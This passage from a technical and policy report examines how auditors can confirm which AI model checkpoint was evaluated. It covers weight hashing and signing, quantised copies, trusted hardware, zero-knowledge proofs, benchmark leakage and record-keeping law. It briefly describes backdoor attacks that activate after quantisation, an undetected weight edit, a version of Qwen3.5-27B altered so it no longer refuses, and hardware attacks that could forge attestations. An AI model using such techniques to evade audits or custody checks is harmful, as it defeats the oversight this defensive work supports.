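The last row follows Zhu and colleagues' definition, which counts two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's answers. Independent models can also be mistaken for related ones. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by a token-based fingerprint, found that independent models trained on overlapping data can look as similar as a model and its fine-tuned descendant.

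A paternity test measures ancestry, but shared ancestry is not enough to establish custody of a model. One of the substitutes in the CertClaim experiments was a version of Qwen3.5-27B altered so that it no longer refused requests. It descends from the genuine model, but a safety report on the genuine model would be badly misleading about it. Matching behaviour is more relevant, but a test establishes it only for the kinds of question the auditor asked. Comparing hashes shows whether two files are the same, provided the auditor can obtain the hash of the file that is actually running.

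### Closed commercial services

Outsiders cannot compare the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, and they have no independent copy to use as a reference. Miao and colleagues used the developers' official APIs as references instead. Such a test can detect when a reseller substitutes another model, but it cannot establish that the official API serves the checkpoint described in the developer's safety report.

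Evaluators could partly fix this by saving a set of answers when they run the safety tests, to use as a reference sample in later comparisons. A harmless change of settings could still cause a mismatch. Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 answers for each reference fingerprint, which cost less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced.

In experiments on closed services, researchers are also less certain which model they are testing. Lu and colleagues accessed their five closed models through a commercial gateway, so they had to trust that it supplied the models it named. In tests on live services, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial services and Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, but nobody can say how many were substitutions without the providers' records.

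Without that number, auditors also have no prior for judging whether a flag is correct. If half of all services substituted models, a flag from the test in the earlier example would be correct 94% of the time instead of 13%.

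## Hashes, signatures and attested hardware for model weights

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can only estimate how likely it is to be the right model. Comparing hashes of the weights gives a definite answer if somebody hashed the right files at the right time and the auditor can trust the comparison. Some developers already sign the models they publish, and researchers have built prototypes for models whose weights must stay secret.

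### Sealing a checkpoint

A checkpoint usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends a single signature over the whole collection. The full procedure has five steps:

1. A program hashes each file. It can split very large files into chunks and hash several at once.
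2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, always in the same format. It can also hash the manifest to get one root hash for the whole model.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. The signing program enters the signature in an append-only log, a public record to which the operator can add entries but from which nobody can quietly remove them. The entry shows that the signature existed by a certain time.
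5. The recipient checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

A manifest that lists the weight files also covers them when they sit outside the software package, where Replicate's version hashes can miss them.

In step 5, the recipient can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The signing library's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*, explains that the software checks a "proof of inclusion". Such logs normally use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one value is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The recipient uses these hashes to recompute the final value and checks that it matches the published one. A log with a million entries has about 20 levels, so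 the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An insider could alter a model after training but before the developer signs it for publication, so the Coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again on publication. If both manifests contain the same hashes, nobody changed the files in between. For a similar reason, New South Wales required samplers to seal the blood container in front of the person being tested.

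Thieves can also steal signing keys. A separate weakness is that someone can alter a file before it is signed. This happened in the attack on the software company SolarWinds, which the Coalition mistakenly gives as an example of leaked keys. The attackers inserted their code into an update before SolarWinds signed it.

Short-lived certificates leave no long-term signing key to steal. The signer logs in to an account, and a service issues a certificate that soon expires. A thief who takes over the account can still sign, but the signature will appear in the public log, where the real owner can find it.

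### How long hashing takes

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports timings for SHA-256 on 140 gigabytes of data, the size of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. The test ran on a rented machine with a fairly slow disk. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing during the download added no measurable time, while hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes.

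Nearly all of those 20 minutes were spent rereading the disk, which would take about 18 minutes at its rated speed. The second pass would take 70 seconds with a disk that delivered 2 gigabytes a second and a processor that could hash the data that fast. The time required is therefore not a good reason to leave a checkpoint unhashed.

Somebody could change files on a disk in the gap between checking them and starting the model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) narrowed this gap by hashing the weights after they are loaded into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. Their program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

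The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights. An ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the method. Sentry was up to 269 times as fast, which would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

The 269-fold gain was for the hash method SHA-3. Ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, so Sentry's advantage with SHA-256 was only 1.1 to 30 times on the main test GPU and up to 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing close to the size of a leading model.

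Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so a developer who fine-tunes only some layers can show that the others did not change. A root hash built from small blocks differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so a custody record has to include the hashing method as well as the hash. Otherwise, an auditor might mistake a change of method for a change of model.

Sentry protects a user from tampering by others but assumes that the user's own machine is trustworthy, so it would not stop a provider from reporting a false hash.

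### Who signs models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a common format for these signatures. Its signing library reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and has since reached 1.1.1. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains the manifest and works with any model format. Developers can sign with a company certificate, a plain key or a short-lived certificate.

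Adoption has begun among companies that publish weights:

- NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It does so just before publication.
- IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face.
- Google's model-sharing site Kaggle tried out automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity, and logs the event.

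The Kaggle prototype can show that a model came from Meta's account rather than an impostor's. Because the model is signed only when it is uploaded, the signature can't confirm that the upload is the checkpoint Meta intended to release. NVIDIA also signs its models late in the process, although less can go wrong when the company that trained a model signs it.

Signatures are useful only if somebody checks them. In July 2026 Kliukovkin wrote that people still had to check signatures by hand when a service loaded a model. He has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of computers. Under his design, KServe would not start a model if its signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace the weights can also delete the signature stored beside them.

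Even an automatic check would accept an older model that the same developer had signed. Kliukovkin would therefore require the signature to name the model and, where possible, the version. This matters for safety reports because an earlier checkpoint could have a valid signature but weaker safeguards.

### Quantised copies

People who run a model on their own computers often use a quantised copy, which has a different hash from the weights the developer signed. Whoever made the copy can sign it too, but the signature shows only where the copy came from, because someone who had tampered with the weights could also sign the result.

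One way to connect the two files is to repeat the quantisation and check whether the hashes match. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a file format for quantised models. None recorded the software build that produced the copy, which other people would need to know to repeat the process reliably, partly because GGUF has no field for it.

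Many of the copies may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai took two files from each of four collections whose publisher had disclosed most of the inputs. Using only the model's public description and the published inputs, they reproduced one of the eight files exactly. They reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an ARM processor after supplying two missing details:

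- the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model;
- whether the software rounds once or twice when it calculates *a* × *b* + *c*.

The rounding can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights, and therefore the values it stores. In the main test, one compiler setting made the two types of processor produce identical files, with no clear loss of quality. That setting was not the default in September 2026.

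Before quantising, many publishers run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same text and model, none of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly. Using the new measurements changed 141 of the 335 parts of the finished copy. The publisher therefore also needs to keep and supply the original measurements, and record their hash.

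Accepting a near match would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.1 billion weights, at the precision they studied, harmless differences between builds could hide almost 2 million small random edits. A deliberate edit was even harder to detect. They slightly changed the weights for one word so that a model answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot, and none of their three statistical checks flagged the change.

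Checking a random sample of the weights does not save much work. If somebody has altered 100 blocks out of a million, an auditor has to check about 30,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

An exact match shows that the copy came from the signed weights, but not that it is equally safe. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which the original model behaves normally and becomes malicious only after honest quantisation. The only way to learn how a quantised copy behaves is to test that copy and record its hash.

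### Records of training

A finished checkpoint has one hash for as long as it exists, but weights in training change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that an auditor therefore has no stable reference hash during training. They suggest storing a snapshot at each step, which could include:

- the weights before and after the step;
- the batch of training data;
- the random seeds and settings;
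- the gradients, which tell the training program how to change the weights.

They also suggest developing training methods that give the same result every time, so that an auditor could repeat a run.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that the snapshots would probably need too much storage. For a 70-billion-weight model, saving only the weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 14 petabytes. The SHA-256 hashes of those snapshots would take 3.2 megabytes.

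Recording a hash at every step but saving the weights only once every thousand steps would take less storage. An auditor could start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the next thousand steps and compare the hashes. This would work only if the repeat gave exactly the same weights, which ordinary training does not do when it is repeated. One reason is that computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

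The training data are easier to record. Developers usually shuffle the data, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole set. Sentry hashes each item separately and adds the results, so the total is the same in any order. A developer could use this total to check that a shuffled training run loaded exactly the listed items, but not to check whether any of those items were poisoned.

### Signed claims and a release gate

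Developers can attach such records to a model as signed claims, each tied to the model's hash. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, how it was made, and its properties, such as a test score. A safety report needs signed test scores so that readers know exactly which weights each score describes. For example, an outside evaluator could sign a statement that a checkpoint with a particular hash scored 48 on a test.

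*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes a gate that would check signed claims before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys a model. The gate would look at the file format, verify any signatures and scan for malicious code. It would then allow, quarantine or block the model, and log each decision.

Suppose a team downloads a checkpoint with no named signer, in a format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. The gate would quarantine the files and list what was missing. The team could then ask the publisher for a signature and a safer format.

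The proposal is four pages long and has a plan for experiments but no results. The gate would be less useful if it often quarantined harmless models, because staff who see constant false alarms may start approving everything. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the false alarm rate. They also say that scanning cannot fully detect backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears.

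The gate can verify that a developer signed a claim about its training data, but not that the claim is true. The Coalition leaves users to decide whose claims to believe, and to trust a signer less after a false claim. This gives companies a reason to be honest if they have a reputation to protect, but it does not help the users who relied on the first false claim.

Banerjee and Aarne add safeguards for deployment. More than one person should have to approve it, someone independent should check that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint, and a log should record who approved it. They also recommend regular checks of the model in service, ideally enforced by hardware.

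### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory the computation uses, so the operator should not be able to read or change it.

An outsider can find out what is running there through remote attestation:

1. As the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads.
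2. The hardware signs these hashes with a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The software can add other values for signature, such as the hash of a model's weights.
3. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of software that experts have inspected.

With attestation, the customer relies on the chip's manufacturer and no longer on the provider's word.

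### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test a model when the provider will not reveal its weights and the auditor will not reveal the questions. It has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the provider loads it into a protected area, which quantises it. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
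2. **Audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model to a protected area, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring code. The software runs the test, and the hardware signs the result together with the hashes of the model, questions and code. The statement goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** Customers send their questions to the model in a protected area, which first checks its hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and the result.

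The last step would let an outsider link an API response to an evaluation, which *Silent Updates* found impossible with all nine providers. It would also catch mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which provide protected areas on rented computers. They tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, ToxicChat for toxic answers, and a summarisation task. For comparison, they ran the same copy on ordinary processors and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

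| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the protected area and eight minutes on the GPU. The protected area costs about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the GPU, so it doesn't account for protection.

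Most of the delay comes from running a language model without a GPU. On the same number of cores, protection slowed the model by only about 10%, though it doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the total overhead to about five times, but they did not test this. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA supports such protection on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues said this protection was limited to one GPU at a time, which would rule out models too large for a single GPU.

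The signed statement from the preparation step proves that the quantised copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that this step lets a provider serve the full model while showing that an audit of the quantised copy is "a valid approximation". In their own experiment, the 4-bit copy scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model, although a difference in the amount of text each could process may explain part of the gap.

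### When the hardware fails

Researchers have broken the protection of such hardware several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks:

- CipherLeaks (2021) extracted secrets by observing how encrypted memory changed.
- Heckler (2024) disrupted protected computations with malicious interrupts, signals that make a processor stop and do something else.
- BadRAM (2025) made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location.

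A manufacturer can fix some faults and stop accepting attestations from the old software, but only after someone reports the fault. An attacker who reads memory could expose the weights or the secret questions, and one who changes the computation or steals the chip's key could produce a convincing attestation for the wrong model. The risk is greatest when the provider owns the computers, because the party with a motive to cheat then has physical access to them.

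Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break every manufacturer's hardware to forge matching results, but could steal the weights or the evaluation questions by breaking any one. A developer worried about theft might therefore prefer a single manufacturer, while a regulator worried about substitution would prefer several.

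### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash, and then produces a proof that a given answer came from running those weights on a given question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The drawback is that producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Schnabl and colleagues described the method in 2025 as "orders of magnitude slower", but did not measure it themselves. The proof also covers only the computation it describes. If that computation leaves out the system prompt or a safety classifier, the provider could change either without invalidating the proof.

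An auditor could request proofs for a random sample of answers. If a provider used the wrong model for a tenth of its answers, checking 44 chosen at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one of the wrong ones. The provider must not know which answers the auditor will choose until it has sent them, or it could run the right model for those 44.

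## Keeping evaluation questions unchanged and secret

Hashes can identify an evaluation set just as they identify a checkpoint, but the questions also have to stay secret. If somebody emails the file to the developer before the test, the model may be trained on the answers, and its score would then be nearly worthless as a measure of ability. Leakage occurs when questions or answers reach a model's developer or training data before the test. Hash checks cannot detect it because it does not change the file.

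### How a test changes under the same name

Evaluators often have good reasons to change a test. They correct wrong answers, drop faulty questions, repair the scoring code, or give models a different prompt or different tools. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has changed in several of these ways. Tiers 1–3 are the main part, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes two changes to the first version:

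- In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens, because they were increasingly running out.
- In January 2026 it fixed a grading fault in one Tier 4 problem and a misstatement in another. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right, and two problems are worth 4.2 percentage points on a test of 48.

A larger revision followed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

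Scores rose sharply on the new version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 35.4% for that model on the old Tier 4, or 17 of the 48 private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% on the new version. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had become twice as good at mathematics.

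The revision cannot explain the whole rise. Removing seven problems that the model had failed would give a score of 17 out of 41, or 41%. If the model had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems and now solved every one, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. The rest of the rise must come from chance or from differences in how the two tests were set up. Chance matters on a test this small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

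Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that models rank in a similar order on both versions. The change therefore affects comparisons between models less than it affects rules with a fixed score threshold. A safety rule that applied to any model scoring above 50% would have covered GPT-5.5 on the new version but not on the old one.

Sometimes several things change at once between tests. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* says that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had changed since. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have used 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290, and that OpenAI may have given the model better software or more computing time. The published scores don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

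The software around a model can affect its score as much as the questions do. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, changing the software that gives a model its tools and instructions changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* warns that the policies, graders and datasets behind its tests also change over time, so readers should generally not compare its results with scores published elsewhere.

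A record of an evaluation should therefore include a version number and hashes of the questions, answers, scoring code, prompt and tool settings. A dated name is not enough. Epoch AI raised the version number after the January corrections, but its page still gives the private Tier 4 set a name dated July 2025. A table on the same page gives a 48-problem Tier 4 set a name dated February 2025, probably by mistake. Epoch AI plans to link each test run to the exact revision of its code, which would remove some of the ambiguity.

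### Leaked programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified also provides some of the clearest evidence of leakage. It has 500 tasks based on real faults in public software, and a model passes a task if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test it had helped create.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the correct repairs and could have revealed them to the other models, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

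These results don't prove that anyone trained on the benchmark itself, because a model could have learned the faults and their repairs from public websites that many developers use for training. The effect on the score is much the same either way. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points leakage added.

The test had other faults. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved and found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that was missing from the task description. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and a score well above that would be a warning sign that a model had such knowledge. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

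OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of leakage. It later withdrew that recommendation too, this time because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Keeping the tasks secret would not have fixed these faults and might have hidden them for longer.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

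Epoch AI never published most of the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI had them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

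The dispute became public through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the discussion, Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the materials for training. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI conceded that the organization should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

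Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a promise not to train on them does not rule out other uses. For example, a developer could run ten checkpoints on the questions and release the highest-scoring one without training on any of them.

When it published its clarification, Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Nobody had therefore been able to check the December score for o3 against a finished holdout. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the later arrangement for the private problems in the first version:

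| | Private problems | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The Tier 4 arrangement is stronger because Epoch AI withholds the questions as well. A developer with only the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them.

### What a holdout can detect

A holdout is part of the evaluation set that the evaluator keeps from the developer. If a model does much better on the questions its developer has than on the holdout, leakage is a likely explanation. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, however, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the holdout. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

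These results are only weak evidence that there was no leakage, because the holdouts are small. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 points higher on the holdout to 25 points lower. An evaluator would need about 390 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath has altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing the holdout at random, and can check for it by testing models from companies that have seen neither group. If those models show the same difference in scores, the cause is probably the problems themselves rather than leakage.

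### Markers, access logs and single-use questions

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in every file of an evaluation set. It has two uses:

1. Developers search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it.
2. Later, an evaluator gives a model the start of the string and asks for the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it.

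Marker strings work only if developers filter for them strictly, as OpenAI recommends, and if the marker stays with the questions. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the marker out, so a model's failure to complete the marker doesn't show that the questions are still secret. Evaluators can also keep automated programs away from the files. OpenAI suggests passwords, and Epoch AI makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can read its test logs. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes models' work only for the public problems.

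An access log records who opened which version of the file, when and why. If questions leak, the log narrows down the possible sources, provided the people who can read the file cannot edit the log. The log should also list the people who wrote the questions, because they know them without opening the file. It cannot show whether someone photographed the questions or what they remembered.

The safest question is one that nobody has used before. The evaluator writes new questions after the developer has fixed the checkpoint, uses them once and then publishes or retires them. Writing new questions each time is expensive and makes results from different years hard to compare. Grading can also be expensive. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians meeting at Harvard for two days to review AI-written proofs.

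Using unsolved problems is another way to avoid leaked answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a test based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One catalogue listed 652 of his problems as unsolved. Another collection, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, contains only problems whose solutions a computer can check. These tests have no answer key to steal, but they are too hard to measure most models. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in the second collection.

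Published work can contain the answer to a question that has been kept secret. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

### Committing to secret questions

When evaluation questions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator changed them after seeing the results. The evaluator can solve this problem with a commitment, which means publishing a hash of the secret file before the test and revealing the file later so that others can check it against the hash.

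An ordinary hash can give the secret away if there are few possibilities. Suppose the secret is the answer to one multiple-choice question, and the evaluator publishes a SHA-256 hash that begins df7e70e5. A developer can hash all four possible answers:

| Answer | Hash begins |
|---|---|
| A | 559aead0 |
| B | df7e70e5 |
| C | 6b23c0d5 |
| D | 3f39d5c3 |

The answer is B. An answer key for ten such questions has only 1,048,576 possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can try in seconds.

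The evaluator therefore adds a salt, a long random value, before hashing. With a salt of 128 random bits, the developer would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible answer. To falsely claim later that the answer was C, the evaluator would have to find another salt that gave the same hash with C, which is impractical.

The same risk arises with longer questions if the developer already has them. OpenAI has every Tier 1–3 question in the first version but lacks 53 solutions. If Epoch AI published an unsalted hash of each question with its answer, and the answer was a whole number below a billion, OpenAI could try every possible answer until the hash matched.

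For a whole evaluation set, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluator fixes the questions, answers, scoring code, prompt and tool settings, and lists their hashes in a manifest.
2. It generates a random salt and keeps it secret.
3. It hashes the salt and manifest together and publishes the result in an append-only log before the developer submits a model.
4. It runs the test and publishes the score.
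5. It gives the salt, manifest and files to a reviewer, who recomputes all the hashes.

The reviewer can be a trusted outsider, so the evaluator need not make the questions public. To reveal a few questions and keep the rest secret, the evaluator can hash each question with its own salt and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree.

A dishonest evaluator could publish commitments to five question sets and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. The log should therefore show how many commitments the evaluator made for each test, and the evaluator should have to account for all of them. A commitment also preserves any mistakes in the questions, so an evaluator that finds errors, as Epoch AI did in FrontierMath, should keep the old files, commit to a new version and list the differences.

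### Questions sent to a developer's API

Testing a closed model makes all these precautions harder to apply, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers. After the first test, the developer could have a copy of every question, and a stronger model might later work out the answers.

This applies to holdouts too. For one comparison on Tier 4, Epoch AI entered all 48 private problems, including the 20 it was withholding from OpenAI, into several companies' chatbots because the models had no API yet. One of the models was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, so OpenAI's computers processed the withheld problems, though that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI kept or read them. The models could also search the web, so parts of a question may have reached other companies as search terms.

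An evaluator can choose who runs an open-weight model. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the host Fireworks instead of DeepSeek's own API, for data security. The model did equally well through both on public benchmarks. But Fireworks produced so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of only 100 Tier 1–3 problems, which made the score less precise. Using a host other than the developer can also make it harder to establish that the evaluator tested the right model, since hosts run the same weights in different ways.

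For closed models, the usual protection is a contract. A useful one would forbid the developer from training on the questions, using them to choose between checkpoints, or letting staff read them. It would also set a date for deletion and let an auditor inspect the access logs. A written contract gives the evaluator something to enforce, unlike the verbal agreement over FrontierMath, but the evaluator may never learn of a breach. To make detection more likely, the evaluator could include a few invented questions with distinctive wrong answers in a file it shares with the developer. If a later model gave those answers, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained on the file.

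Protected hardware would reduce the need for trust, as long as it is secure. Before sending questions to a system such as Attestable Audits, the evaluator could check that the system's software does not store them or pass them on. The evaluator would also have to block web searches during the test, since a search could send the questions outside the system.

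## Record-keeping law, courts and accredited evaluators for AI

The law can require a developer to keep records even if the developer would refuse to sign a contract about secret questions or run its models on attested hardware. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all impose record-keeping duties on developers of the most capable models, but none requires them to keep the checkpoint that evaluators tested.

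### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and show the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. CSET writes that regulators will presume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

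The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the Code, asks for a unique identifier and gives "Llama 3.1-405B" as an example. That name does not identify a single snapshot, because Meta released the model in several versions, including one trained to follow instructions. The form also asks for evidence of authenticity "where available", such as a hash if the provider distributes the files or a web address if it offers a service. A web address shows where customers send their questions but not which weights produce the answers. The form therefore suggests a hash for models that outsiders can hash themselves, but only an address for closed models, where a hash from the provider would be more useful.

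The Code's chapter on safety and security, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires a report to the AI Office on each of the most advanced models. The report must include:

- the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ;
- the system prompt;
- all evaluation results that bear on the most serious risks, and how the developer ran and scored the tests;
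- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

The AI Office could send the inputs from the samples to the public service and compare the answers with those in the samples. Five samples are far too few to identify a model, since the statistical tests described earlier needed hundreds. The right to ask for more is therefore important. The report must also compare scores across versions, but the developer does not have to identify the checkpoint behind each score.

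Developers must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years after a model's release. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds that they must keep old versions of the model's documentation and protect them from "unintended alterations". Protecting records from accidental changes would not stop someone from changing one on purpose, as the analyst in Colorado did.

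A developer could delete a model's weights long before the ten-year record-keeping period ends, leaving records of a checkpoint that no longer exists. The Code clearly allows for deletion, since its security duties end when a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The Code's closest equivalent to a custody log is a registry of every device and location where a developer stores unreleased weights. The registry is meant to prevent theft, but a developer could make it much more useful for identifying models by adding each checkpoint's hash.

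The Code is stricter about changes. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the earlier case for its safety, the developer must complete a new risk assessment, including evaluations, before releasing the change. Further training, new tools and more computing power per answer can count as such changes. The developer must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

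Abraham and Bucknall argue that current duties attach mainly to the weights and not to the rest of the service, and they want clearer triggers than a "material" change. This criticism applies only partly to the Code, because it requires the system prompt and treats new tools as a possible reason to reassess the model.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With access to a model, the AI Office can run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's report. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

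### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet all these requirements without identifying a specific snapshot of the model.

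Each large developer decides when a model counts as substantially modified, explains this in a published framework and must then follow it. One company might count a new system prompt as a substantial modification, while another might count only further training. The law does not separately require new tests.

The duty to keep records is also narrow. A developer that removes sensitive information from its published report must keep that information for five years, but the duty does not cover test logs that were never part of the report.

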